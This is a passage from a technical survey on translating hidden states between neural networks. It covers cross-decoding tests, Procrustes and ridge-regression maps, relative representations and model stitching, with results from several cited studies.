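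To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer matched, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA, a common measure based on similarities between all inputs, and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well two sets of states match after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Nearest-neighbour overlap kept its correlation of about 0.85. They proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near which others, without agreeing on the distances. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since full convergence would imply it.

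*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on numerical values. The paper adds a global measure that also ignores exact distances. This measure connects all the inputs into the shortest possible tree in each model, then counts the links that the two trees share. This overlap also increased with capability after the correction for chance. When the lengths of shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. These results suggest that models converge on which inputs are related, at every scale, but much less on the exact distances between them.

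Other critics question the interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the states are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone cannot settle what a state represents, because a state that correlates with one thing usually correlates with others. These objections matter for the claim about reality, but for someone building a channel it matters more that the main experiments compared vision models with language models, a harder case than two language models trained on similar text.

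### Shared geometry with unreadable coordinates

Even if the strongest version of the hypothesis were true, and the distance between any two messages were the same in both models, one model still could not decode the other's raw states. Models A and B above already meet this condition. The messages (3, 1) and (0, 1) are 3 apart in A, where their states are (3, 1) and (0, 1), and 3 apart in B, where their states are (−1, 3) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn preserves all distances, so the models' nearest-neighbour overlap would be 100%, but B's decoder would still return (1, −3) for A's state (3, 1). Rotating either model's states doesn't affect the measures in this debate, but it does change what a decoder returns, because the decoder's weights fit one particular set of coordinates.

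Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) show the same thing in trained networks in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. They trained the same autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, several times on images of handwritten digits. Each run placed the digits at different coordinates but kept the distances between them roughly the same.

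They also compared FastText and Word2Vec, two older collections of word vectors trained on different text. For about 20,000 shared words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was 0.01, about the same as for unrelated directions. They then described each word by its similarities to 300 reference words, computed separately within each collection. The average similarity between a word's two descriptions was 0.86. Even then, only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both collections.

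The kind of translation that can work depends on how much structure two models share. If all distances match, a rotation is enough, as it is for A and B. If the representations match only up to a linear map, the adapter also has to stretch some directions. If only neighbours match, a linear adapter may fail, because a curved distortion that no single matrix can undo can still keep most neighbours in place.

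## Testing whether one model can decode another's states

Similarity scores cannot show whether one model can decode another's states, so a builder has to test this directly. In *cross-decoding*, the builder gives one model's state to another model's decoder and compares the output with the original message. The test is *zero-shot* if nobody has fitted or trained anything on that pair of models.

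### The procedure

The simplest version needs models whose states have the same shape, and messages that none of the models saw in training.

1. Run each message through the sender's encoder and save the state, along with anything else the decoder needs, such as a record of which positions are padding.
2. Give the saved state to the sender's own decoder and score how much of the message it recovers.
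3. Give the same saved state to every other decoder, using the same rule for picking output tokens.
4. Repeat with each model as the sender, and enter the scores in a table with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver.

The diagonal of the table shows how well each model decodes its own states. If a decoder does badly there, its failure on another model's states means little. The table should include both directions of each pair, because one model may decode the other's states better than the reverse. The scores should also be compared with chance. Chance is easy to calculate for random strings, but with ordinary sentences a decoder can ignore the state, write common words and still get some of them right.

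Shuffling the messages reveals that problem. The tester gives the receiver the state of a different message and scores the output against the original message. If the score hardly drops, the receiver was not using the state.

Copies of the sender are also useful controls. An exact clone should score the same as the sender's own decoder, and if it doesn't, the code that swaps states has a bug. Retraining a model from the same seed tests whether the training recipe reproduces the same coordinates. Anyone who downloads models labeled with different seeds should check that their starting weights differ. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that some models in PolyPythia, a public set of small language models, did not have different starting weights despite their labels, so they had to retrain two models to get a valid comparison.

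With language models, the tester replaces the receiver's states at a chosen layer and then runs the remaining layers. This can fail for reasons unrelated to compatibility. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found that the state at the first token position was very large and depended little on the content, and that replacing it ruined everything the receiver generated afterwards. The paper's final experiment instead replaced the state at the last token of a short prompt.

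Researchers can detect damage of this kind by putting the receiver's own states back through the same code and, separately, by inserting random vectors of the usual length. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, used both controls when they sent states from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Without any inserted states, the receiver answered 8.8% of 396 questions correctly. It scored the same with its own states put back, so the code worked. It scored 0.8% with the sender's states, which had been translated by a fitted linear map and rescaled to the right length. Translated states from a different question gave 0.5%, and random vectors gave zero. The receiver therefore showed no sign of decoding the translated states, even though their cosine similarity to its own states was about 0.97.

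That similarity may mean little. When Cárdenas Piepereit averaged a model's states over all tokens, almost any two words had a cosine near 1, because the large state at the first position dominated the average. A tester can check how much of a high cosine comes from such a shared component by also calculating the cosine for mismatched pairs.

Zhang and Xin's task was also poorly suited to showing that a channel can help, because the receiver already had the question and its context in the prompt. When the receiver got a written message from the sender in place of the context, it scored 8.3%. If text makes no difference on this task, states probably won't help much either.

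### Allowing a translation

Failure to decode raw states shows only that the two models use different coordinates. The next step is to fit maps from the sender's states $h$ to the receiver's, starting with the least flexible map.

| Map | Form | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $h$ | The models already share coordinates |
| Orthogonal | $Qh$, with $Q^\top Q = I$ | A rotation or reflection separates them |
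| Affine | $Wh + b$ | They also differ by stretching or a shift |
| Small neural network | $g(h)$ | A learned curved map can connect them |

Success with a very flexible map is weaker evidence about the two models, because the map could in effect decode the message itself and re-encode it for the receiver.

The tester fits each map on one set of paired examples and scores it on another. The second set has to contain new messages. If it only rewords the same few messages, a map can pass by memorising where each one goes.

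*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) trained a separate encoder on each person's brain scans. When a decoding head trained on one encoder's states received another encoder's states directly, its performance collapsed. Mapping those states into the first encoder's space restored much of the performance.

A translation that scores well on one measure may not be usable by the receiver. Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate between three pairs of language models. Out of 20 questions, the translated state was closest to the receiver's own state for the same question 45% to 50% of the time, against 5% by chance. But inserting the translated states during generation had an effect in only one pair. Phi-3-mini's text came closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials with states from Qwen2-0.5B, and in none with states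 from an unrelated question. The two pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver scored zero.

### Three small transformers

Okatan and colleagues ran the zero-shot part of this procedure on the three small transformers described earlier, which they call M1, M2 and M3. Each has four encoder and four decoder layers. The vocabulary has 86 entries, including three special markers, and the random strings are 8 to 30 characters long. Training took eight passes over the 6,000 strings, or fewer than 400 weight updates.

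For each test string, the researchers kept the encoder's state fixed and swapped the decoder, which always picked its most probable next character. They reported the share of strings recovered exactly, the share of characters in the right place, and an edit similarity based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the output into the original string.

| Sender | Receiver | Exact strings | Characters | Edit similarity |
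|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | M1 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| M1 | Exact clone of M1 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| M1 | M1 retrained from the same seed | 91.8% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| M1 | M2 | 0% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| M1 | M3 | 0% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| M2 | M2 | 88.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| M3 | M3 | 86.5% | 97.9% | 98.9% |

Guessing at random among 86 entries would be right 1.2% of the time, so M2 and M3 did no better than chance. The result is easy to interpret because the strings were random, so a decoder couldn't fill gaps with plausible words. Okatan and colleagues list only M1 as the sender in mismatched pairs, but they report that no pair of differently seeded models recovered a single string exactly.

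They summarise the result as the *decoder-binding advantage*,

$$\mathsf{Adv}_{\text{bind}}=\text{Acc}_{\text{self}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{cross}},$$

where both terms are the share of correct characters. Here it is about 97 percentage points. This is a clear demonstration that the same architecture, data and training recipe do not give two models the same coordinates.

The decoder-binding advantage does not measure how different the models are, because Okatan and colleagues fitted no adapter, not even a rotation. Models A and B from the two-number example would also have a large advantage, though they differ only by a quarter turn. The paper mentions that an attacker might try adapters but does not test them, and its proposal to treat weights as a key depends on the result of that test.

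The paper's other measurements can't fill this gap. The distance between the weights of M1 and M2 is about 325, but just reordering hidden units can also produce a large distance. The models' first-layer attention patterns were quite alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. Okatan and colleagues conclude that compatibility depends on the whole stack of layers and not on any single attention map. This is plausible, but a rotation of the state alone could also cause complete failure.

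The same-seed model was identical to M1, so it served only as a second clone. No model in the experiment started from M1's weights and then trained differently, so the results can't show whether starting from the same weights is enough for compatibility.

### Six groups of language-model cells

The experiments in Marincat (2026), *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, include such models and also try fitted maps. Marincat built groups of four *cells*, each a copy of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The cells work in a fixed order, and each passes the next a *packet* of two 896-number vectors. A cell has no other way to communicate with the next one.

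Each question gives a starting value from 0 to 16 and up to three operations written in words. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, so starting at 12, adding 9 gives 4, and doubling that gives 8. The first cell gets only the starting value from the question, and each later cell gets only its own operation, so the packets have to carry the running value along the chain. Guessing gets one answer in 17 right, an accuracy of about 0.059.

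Because every possible message is one of 17 known values, the tester can check exactly what a packet conveys. Marincat replaced packets with ones from other questions that had reached the same running value. In the six groups that went on to the later study, 94% to 100% of previously correct answers stayed correct after this swap. Inserting a packet with a different value usually changed the answer to the one arithmetic predicts.

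Marincat then tested whether one group could use another group's packets. Six groups give 30 directed pairs. In four pairs, the two groups had the same starting weights but saw their training examples in a different order. In the other 26, the starting weights differed. These weights were only the 4.3 million trained weights in a small adapter and in the parts that read and write packets. All the groups used the same frozen language model, so they had far more in common than M1 and M2.

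For each pair, Marincat tried raw packets, an orthogonal map, an affine map and a neural network with 64 hidden units. The fits used packets from two middle positions in the chain, with nine of the 17 values. The tests covered the other eight values and the other positions, with different sequences of operations and different wording. A pair passed only if at least 90% of insertions worked in every test category. Marincat fixed these rules before seeing any scores.

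One of the two pairs of groups with shared starting weights had perfect scores with raw packets in every category and in both directions. It also passed on a new set of operations with different wording. The other pair was only partly compatible. Its lowest category score was 0.875 in one direction and 0.750 in the other.

Every map failed in all 26 directions between groups with different starting weights. These are the scores on values not used to fit the maps.

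| Map | Lowest and highest scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.000 to 0.250 | 0.041 |
| Orthogonal | 0.025 to 0.700 | 0.356 |
| Affine | 0.000 to 0.425 | 0.199 |
| Neural network | 0.000 to 0.325 | 0.103 |

The raw result is strong evidence that sharing a pretrained model does not make learned messages compatible. The results for fitted maps are harder to interpret.

### What the failed translations mean

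Despite the results in the table, a simple map can translate familiar values between the groups' codes. In packets from new positions in the chain, the orthogonal maps scored between 0.889 and 1.000 on the nine values they had been fitted to, with a mean of 0.998. The rotations therefore kept working at other stages of the computation. They had trouble only with unfamiliar values, where their mean of 0.356 was still about six times chance.

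Nine values are very few for an 896-dimensional space. After the fit subtracts their average, the typical packets for nine values differ along at most eight directions in each of the two vectors, or 16 in all. Packets with the same value also vary a little, but that variation may not show where the other eight values lie. If those values use further directions, the fit has almost no data to determine how to rotate them. Two groups' codes could therefore differ by an exact rotation and still fail this test.

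The test can be passed. If both groups placed the 17 values around a circle, for instance, two dimensions would hold the whole code and nine values would be more than enough. The failure rules out relations that simple, at least those the fits could detect in packets with this much variation.

Scores also fell as the maps became more flexible, which suggests that the fits had too few examples. Every orthogonal map is also an affine map, so the affine family contained maps as good as the orthogonal ones, but the fitting procedure didn't find them. Marincat notes that the neural networks drifted towards memorising the values used for fitting.

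A positive control would help show whether there is no map or too little data to find one. One could rotate a group's packets by a known random matrix and check whether nine values are enough to recover the rotation. It would also help to fit on 16 of the 17 values and test on the one left out, repeating this for each value.

The failure matters most when a system has to send new kinds of message, because its map must then work beyond the fitted examples, so Marincat had good reason to hold values back. But if a channel has only 17 possible messages, the fit could include all of them. Given the near-perfect scores on fitted values, a rotation would then probably work for most pairs, and an eavesdropper with examples of all 17 values could use it as well as a legitimate receiver could.

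### Reusing a trained interface

Marincat's results give little evidence that keeping the parts that read and write packets saves training time when a group has to learn a new task. In one case, the old parts were a serious handicap.

That case was a group whose cells could all see the whole question during training. It was the only one of ten groups trained this way that learned to answer three-operation questions well. It needed its packets, but their meaning depended heavily on the question. Replacing a packet with one from another question that had the same running value preserved the answer only 12% to 25% of the time.

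Marincat retrained this group on new operations in three versions, each starting from the same adapter and receiving 5,000 updates. The group correctly answered 0.065 of unseen three-operation questions with the old interface frozen, which is close to guessing, 0.169 with the old interface free to change, and 0.857 with a new random interface. All three versions fell to chance without their packets, so the successful one relied on the channel.

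The adapter was evidently able to learn the new task, but the old interface held it back even when training could change every weight in the interface. This result comes from one group and one stream of training data, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. The old interface made little difference for two groups whose packets were interchangeable between questions, with final accuracy between 0.042 below and 0.025 above that of a fresh interface. However, an interface for 17 values takes little training to learn from scratch, and an inherited one might be more useful in a channel that carries more information.

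### What shared starting weights preserve

The perfectly compatible pair shows that sharing starting weights can keep two groups' coordinates the same even when their training examples come in a different order. But only two sets of starting weights appeared twice in the audit, and the second pair was partially compatible, so the results don't establish how reliably this happens.

Identical starting weights were not enough to make groups compatible when their training conditions differed. Marincat also compared two groups that had the same starting weights and the same sequence of questions. In one group, each cell received only its own part of the question. In the other, every cell received the whole question with its own part marked. At the first two links in the chain, a packet from one group preserved the other's answer in only 4% to 8% of cases, even when it had the right value. At the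 last link, the figures were 57% in one direction and 31% in the other.

The diagonal of the table shows that the group with full view of the question did poorly even with its own packets from other questions, which worked in 13%, 18% and 49% of cases at the three links. Its trouble with foreign packets therefore comes partly from using packets out of context, and different coordinates can't fully explain it.

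Small differences in training can matter much more when a network starts from random weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same starting weights, the same data order and no other source of randomness, except that they changed a single weight in one classifier at the start of training. The two classifiers reached different solutions with a region of high loss between them, and reordering the hidden units did not remove that region. The same changes had far less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

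Even a rounding difference between processors could therefore prevent a lost decoder from being rebuilt from its seed. Kwok and colleagues did not test this directly, because they measured losses and similarity but did not swap decoders.

They also found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The stability of pretrained networks may help explain why Marincat's pair was compatible, since nearly all its weights were pretrained and frozen.

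Starting weights can leave a detectable trace without making two models compatible. *SeedPrints* identifies language models by biases in their predictions that come from the random starting weights and exist before any training. A match can indicate that two models share an origin, but someone who wants to exchange states between them still has to run the cross-decoding test.

Having the same starting weights also once seemed necessary for *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that has no obvious connection with it. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers written by a teacher with a favourite animal comes to prefer the same animal. Early experiments found little transfer between models with different starting weights. The theoretical explanation was that a training step on the teacher's output tends to move a student towards the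 teacher if both began at the same point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also assumes a shared start in its analysis. Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, called shared initialisation the "critical enabler" of transfer, but their comparison is weak. Their same-start students began as copies of the trained teacher, so they may have had the trait from the outset, and one group of different-start students scored nearly as high (20.0 percentage points above guessing, against 23.6). In October 2026, Tang and colleagues showed that a shared start is unnecessary by finding transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture. In Pythia models trained on number lists, the effect was still much stronger when teacher and student shared the same model. The student's preference for the target animal exceeded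 that of every control in 97% of same-model runs, compared with 19% when both starting weights and data order differed. When students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities instead, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

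## Fitting a translation between two models' states

Fitting a map between two models' states requires paired examples, which are the states both models produce for the same inputs. With enough pairs, standard matrix algebra often gives a usable translation in seconds.

### From paired examples to a map

The procedure is nearly the same for every kind of map.

1. Choose inputs that resemble the messages the channel will carry, and set some aside for testing. Keep each message whole, because tokens from one text have related states and splitting them would make the test too easy.
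2. Run each input through both models. Store the sender's states as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the receiver's as the columns of $Y$, in the same order.
3. Subtract the average state from each matrix, and rescale the states if necessary.
4. Fit the map from $X$ to $Y$.
5. Translate the held-out states, undo the receiver's rescaling, add its average back, and pass the result to its decoder.

Subtracting each model's average state, or *centring*, removes any constant offset between the models. The averages should come from the fitting examples alone, because future messages aren't available when the channel is in use. With language models, it also helps to leave out the unusually large state at the first token position.

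The simplest rescaling divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that a few large coordinates don't outweigh the rest. But if two models' states differ by a general rotation, rescaling both sets this way usually means that a rotation can no longer map one to the other. *Whitening* also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that the states vary equally in every direction. If an invertible linear map connects the two sets of states exactly, whitening both leaves only a rotation to find. But whitening magnifies directions in which the states barely vary, and those may contain mostly noise.

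### Fitting a rotation

The best orthogonal map minimises the total squared distance between the translated states and the receiver's own:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\;\lVert QX-Y\rVert_F^2 .$$

Mathematicians call this the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, and it has an exact solution. One first computes the cross-correlation matrix $YX^\top$, which records how strongly each receiver coordinate varies with each sender coordinate. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The best map is then

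$$Q=UV^\top .$$

This follows from expanding the squared distance into $\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top YX^\top)$. Only the last term depends on $Q$, so the best $Q$ maximizes the trace. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into $\mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)$, with $Z=V^\top Q^\top U$. Since $Z$ is orthogonal, its diagonal entries are at most 1. The trace is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives $Q=UV^\top$.

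Models A and B, whose states differ by a quarter turn, make a small test case. Suppose a builder has two pairs. A's state (1, 0) goes with B's state (0, 1), and A's (0, 1) goes with B's (−1, 0). No centring is necessary, because both models represent the message (0, 0) as (0, 0). Here $X$ is the identity matrix, so

$$YX^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is already orthogonal, so $UV^\top$ is the matrix itself. It turns A's state (3, 1) into (−1, 3), which B decodes correctly by reversing the quarter turn.

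Now suppose that B's saved states contain small errors, so that (1, 0) goes with (0, 1.2) and (0, 1) with (−0.8, 0). An unrestricted matrix can match both pairs exactly:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.8\\1.2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unrestricted matrix has no error on the fitted pairs, but it sends (3, 1) to (−0.8, 3.6), which B decodes as (3.6, 0.8). The Procrustes fit discards the singular values 1.2 and 0.8 and recovers the exact quarter turn, so B decodes the message correctly. This is a small case of *overfitting*, because the more flexible map fits the noise in the pairs and therefore does worse on a new message. If B really did stretch its coordinates this way, the unrestricted matrix would be the right one.

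### Ridge regression and nonlinear maps

The least-squares fit among all linear maps is $W=YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}$, as long as there are enough pairs for the inverse to exist. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises $\lVert WX-Y\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, which gives

$$W=YX^\top(XX^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The penalty mainly shrinks the translation in directions where the sender's states vary little. If $s$ is the singular value of $X$ for some direction, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares solution in that direction by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 when $s^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. Builders usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on inputs that are in neither the fitting set nor the test set. If a rotation already works fairly well, they can instead penalise the distance from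 the Procrustes solution, so that the translation stays close to that rotation in poorly measured directions.

A small nonlinear map can take the form

$$g(h)=Wh+b+V\,\sigma(Uh),$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $U$ and $V$ are now trained weights. It helps to start from the fitted linear map with $V$ at zero, so that training only has to learn a correction, and to stop when the error on unseen inputs begins to rise.

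Procrustes is a good first choice for two models with the same design and different seeds, especially when pairs are scarce. Ridge regression needs more data but suits models of different widths, or states that differ by stretching. A nonlinear map is worth trying if the receiver still decodes badly and adding pairs no longer reduces the linear map's error on new inputs. It is the riskiest of the three outside the range of its training pairs, because nothing constrains its shape there.

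### How many pairs a fit needs

A linear map between two $d$-dimensional spaces has $d^2$ unknown entries. Each pair gives $d$ equations, one for each coordinate of the receiver's state. Without noise, $d$ pairs are enough if the sender's states are linearly independent. An unknown offset requires one more pair.

With fewer pairs, many different matrices fit perfectly. For example, if we use only the first pair for A and B, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest matrix that fits it sends (3, 1) to (0, 3), which B decodes as (3, 0). The second number is lost even though the matrix fits the pair with no error.

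Orthogonal maps have only $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters but need almost as many pairs as general linear maps. The first pair fixes $d-1$ parameters, since the map cannot change the state's length. The second fixes only $d-2$, because the map must also preserve the angle between the two states, and each later pair fixes one fewer. After $d-1$ independent pairs, two maps are still possible, and they differ by a reflection. For A and B, the single pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) allows both the correct quarter turn and a swap of the two coordinates. The swap would make B decode (3, 1) as (3, −1).

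Fitting a map for hidden states in Qwen3-4B takes at least 2,560 independent pairs, about as many as the tokens in a few pages of text. Each of the 288 value spaces in the model's KV cache has 128 dimensions and needs only 128 pairs, and the same text can supply the pairs for all 288. If the states of all messages lie in a 50-dimensional part of the space, 50 pairs can fix the map there, but the map is then unreliable for any message whose states lie outside that part.

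Noise raises these numbers considerably. Suppose each receiver coordinate includes independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that the sender's state cannot predict, and the sender's states follow a Gaussian distribution. For a least-squares fit on $n$ pairs, regression theory gives the average squared error per coordinate as

$$\sigma^2\left(1-\frac{d}{n}\right)\ \text{on the fitted pairs},\qquad \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)\ \text{on new ones}.$$

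These are the values for states of 2,560 numbers, in units of $\sigma^2$.

| Pairs | Error on fitted pairs | Error on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0 | No finite average |
| 2,816 | 0.09 | 11.0 |
| 5,120 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 25,600 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

When the number of pairs equals the width of the states, the translation fits those pairs perfectly but is least reliable on new ones. As pairs are added, the error on fitted pairs rises towards the noise level and the error on new pairs falls towards it. A wide gap between the two errors usually indicates overfitting. Ten pairs per dimension is a reasonable target for plain least squares, and ridge regression can work with fewer. Real states are not Gaussian, and tokens from the same text are not independent, so the table is only a rough guide.

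### Relative representations

When Moschella and colleagues compared two collections of word vectors through shared reference words, they were using a method that avoids fitting a map. In these relative representations, the reference inputs are called *anchors*, and a list of cosine similarities to the anchors' states in the same model replaces each state. If $e(x)$ is the state for input $x$ and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the anchors, the description is

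$$r(x)=\big(\cos(e(x),e(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(e(x),e(a_k))\big).$$

Rotating a model's states doesn't change the description, because rotations preserve angles. Suppose the anchor messages have states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A. A's state (3, 1) then has cosine similarities of about 0.95 and 0.32 to them. In B the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the state (−1, 3) has the same two similarities. The two models can also have different widths, because the length of the description depends only on the number of anchors.

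The description loses information about length because cosine similarity ignores it, so a decoder could not distinguish the message (3, 1) from (6, 2). Cosine similarity also changes if one model's states are shifted, so the method works best when states are roughly centred. The main practical drawback is that a decoder trained on ordinary states cannot use these descriptions. Someone has to train a decoder on relative coordinates first. That decoder can then work zero-shot with any compatible encoder that has processed the anchors.

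Moschella and colleagues tested this on autoencoders trained with five seeds on four image datasets. When they joined an encoder and a decoder from different runs, the average reconstruction error was 100.6 with ordinary states and 8.2 with relative ones. When both parts came from the same run, the errors were 1.6 and 2.8 respectively. Relative states thus prevented most of the increase in error, but the error still roughly tripled.

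They also trained a classifier on an English language model's states to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then gave it states from models for other languages. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The classifier scored 90.1 with its own encoder, 82.8 with the Spanish encoder and 65.7 with the Japanese one. With ordinary states, it scored 43.7 for Spanish and 48.7 for Japanese. Anchors taken from parallel Wikipedia sentences gave similar scores (78.5 for Spanish and 66.3 for Japanese), so anchors do not have to resemble the messages closely.

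The losses were larger on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A classifier trained with one vision transformer scored 78.9 with its own encoder and 48.3 with a smaller transformer's. Decoders trained with RexNet did especially poorly. RexNet's states had more coordinates than there were anchors, so the list of similarities to the anchors was too short to determine a state's direction, which may explain part of the loss.

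Later work has relaxed several of the method's requirements. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (Moschella, 2024) describes extensions for cases where the kind of map between two spaces is unknown and for cases where few anchors are available. Maiorca also presents a method that inverts the relative description to produce a state in the receiver's coordinates, which the receiver's original decoder can use.

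### Translating directly into the receiver's coordinates

Anchors are paired examples, so one can also use them to fit a map. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) did this in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* and left the receivers' decoders unchanged. They call the method zero-shot because nothing is retrained, although it does fit a map for each pair of models. They added zeros to the shorter states where the widths differed, and standardised each coordinate using only the anchors.

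The researchers paired a range of pretrained image encoders with linear classifiers trained on other encoders' states, and separately did the same with text encoders. The scores are averages over all the pairings.

| Dataset | Own encoder | Raw states | Relative | Affine | Least squares | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
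| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Direct translation did better than relative coordinates on every dataset, and a plain rotation was among the best maps. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that these encoders differ mostly by an orthogonal map.

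The weaker least-squares results may reflect too few anchor pairs, as with Marincat's affine maps. The number of pairs was comparable to the width of the states, which is where least squares overfits most. The affine map did better despite being even more flexible. It was fitted by gradient descent, which can act like a mild ridge penalty if it stops before matching every pair exactly.

Maiorca and colleagues found that an affine map translated slightly better than a rotation between two copies of an autoencoder trained from different random seeds. They used 1,000 anchors and states of 500 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error fell from 0.34 without translation to 0.05 with the affine map and 0.06 with a rotation fitted by Procrustes. The cosine similarity between the translated states and the receiver's own was 0.96 with the affine map and 0.94 with the rotation. From differences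 like these, they infer that a wider class of maps than rotations connects the autoencoders' spaces.

A receiver can perform better on translated states than on its usual input. In a test on news articles with photographs, some classifiers trained on image states did better when given translated states of the article's text, because the text encoders were better at identifying the topic.

These successes are consistent with Marincat's failed translations. The anchors were a random sample, so they probably included nearly every class in the test, and Marincat's maps also did well on familiar values but failed on new ones. In addition, a classifier with a few broad categories tolerates small errors that could change a word or number in a message.

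### Training a map on the receiver's task

Procrustes and ridge regression fit the map to reproduce the receiver's own state, an approach called *direct matching*. They penalize an error by its size, whatever its direction, but the decoder's output may depend on a direction in which states hardly vary and not on one in which they vary widely. *Model stitching* instead trains the map using a loss on the resulting output. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), where they joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another through a *stitching layer* and trained that layer on the classification task.

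Training a translation on the task can work much better than matching the two models' states directly. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. On ResNet-20, a stitching layer trained on the task kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy, falling to about 80% of it at the worst point, just after the first layer. Direct matching by least squares failed badly at several layers. Starting the task training from the least-squares map gave the most stable results.

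*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found a similar problem when joining two large image models, SigLIP and DINOv2. Matching their states at the join left a relatively large error in the final features. One can instead train the map to reproduce those final features, which accounts for the later layers without requiring task labels.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to measure how similar networks are. Let $r$ be the sender's early layers, $A_{>\ell}$ the receiver's layers after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{S}$ a family of simple maps. With $\mathcal{L}$ as the error on the task, they define the *stitching penalty* as

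$$\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big)-\mathcal{L}(A).$$

A penalty of zero means that the receiver works as well with the sender's layers as with its own. The penalty was at most 3 percentage points of error between networks with different starting weights, and at most 5 between a network trained with labels and one trained without them. Early layers trained on more data could even improve a weaker receiver. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for an "Anna Karenina" view, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

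A stitching layer might also do some of the task itself, so an untrained network was stitched in as a control. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, which shows that the stitching layer can't make use of just any input. It might still exploit other differences between classes.

### Stitches between networks with nothing in common

*Model Stitching* (2023) raised early doubts about stitching as a measure of similarity. It reported that layers far apart in a network could often be joined with high accuracy, even though researchers generally believe such layers perform different functions.

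*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) applies a more basic check, that each layer of a network should be most similar to itself. When similarity was measured with stitching layers trained on the task, only 64% of layers in ResNet-18 and 24% in a small vision transformer passed. With direct matching, every layer passed. Detectors trained to tell the receiver's normal states from the stitched ones could, in most cases, separate them completely. The stitched networks were still accurate because training had produced unusual states that happened to give the right answers.

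In a channel, an adapter trained on one task may produce such states, which work for that task but are of little use to the receiver on another. Balogh and Jelasity recommend measuring similarity by direct matching, and consider task training suitable mainly for showing that two layers are *not* compatible.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) give two counterexamples in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour, each corresponding to one digit, and stitched it into another that recognised handwritten digits in greyscale. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task, although the colour network was never trained on digits. They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet photographs into a birdsong classifier. When they joined the two just before the last layer, the stitched network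 scored 88.4% on ten classes, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong model on recordings.

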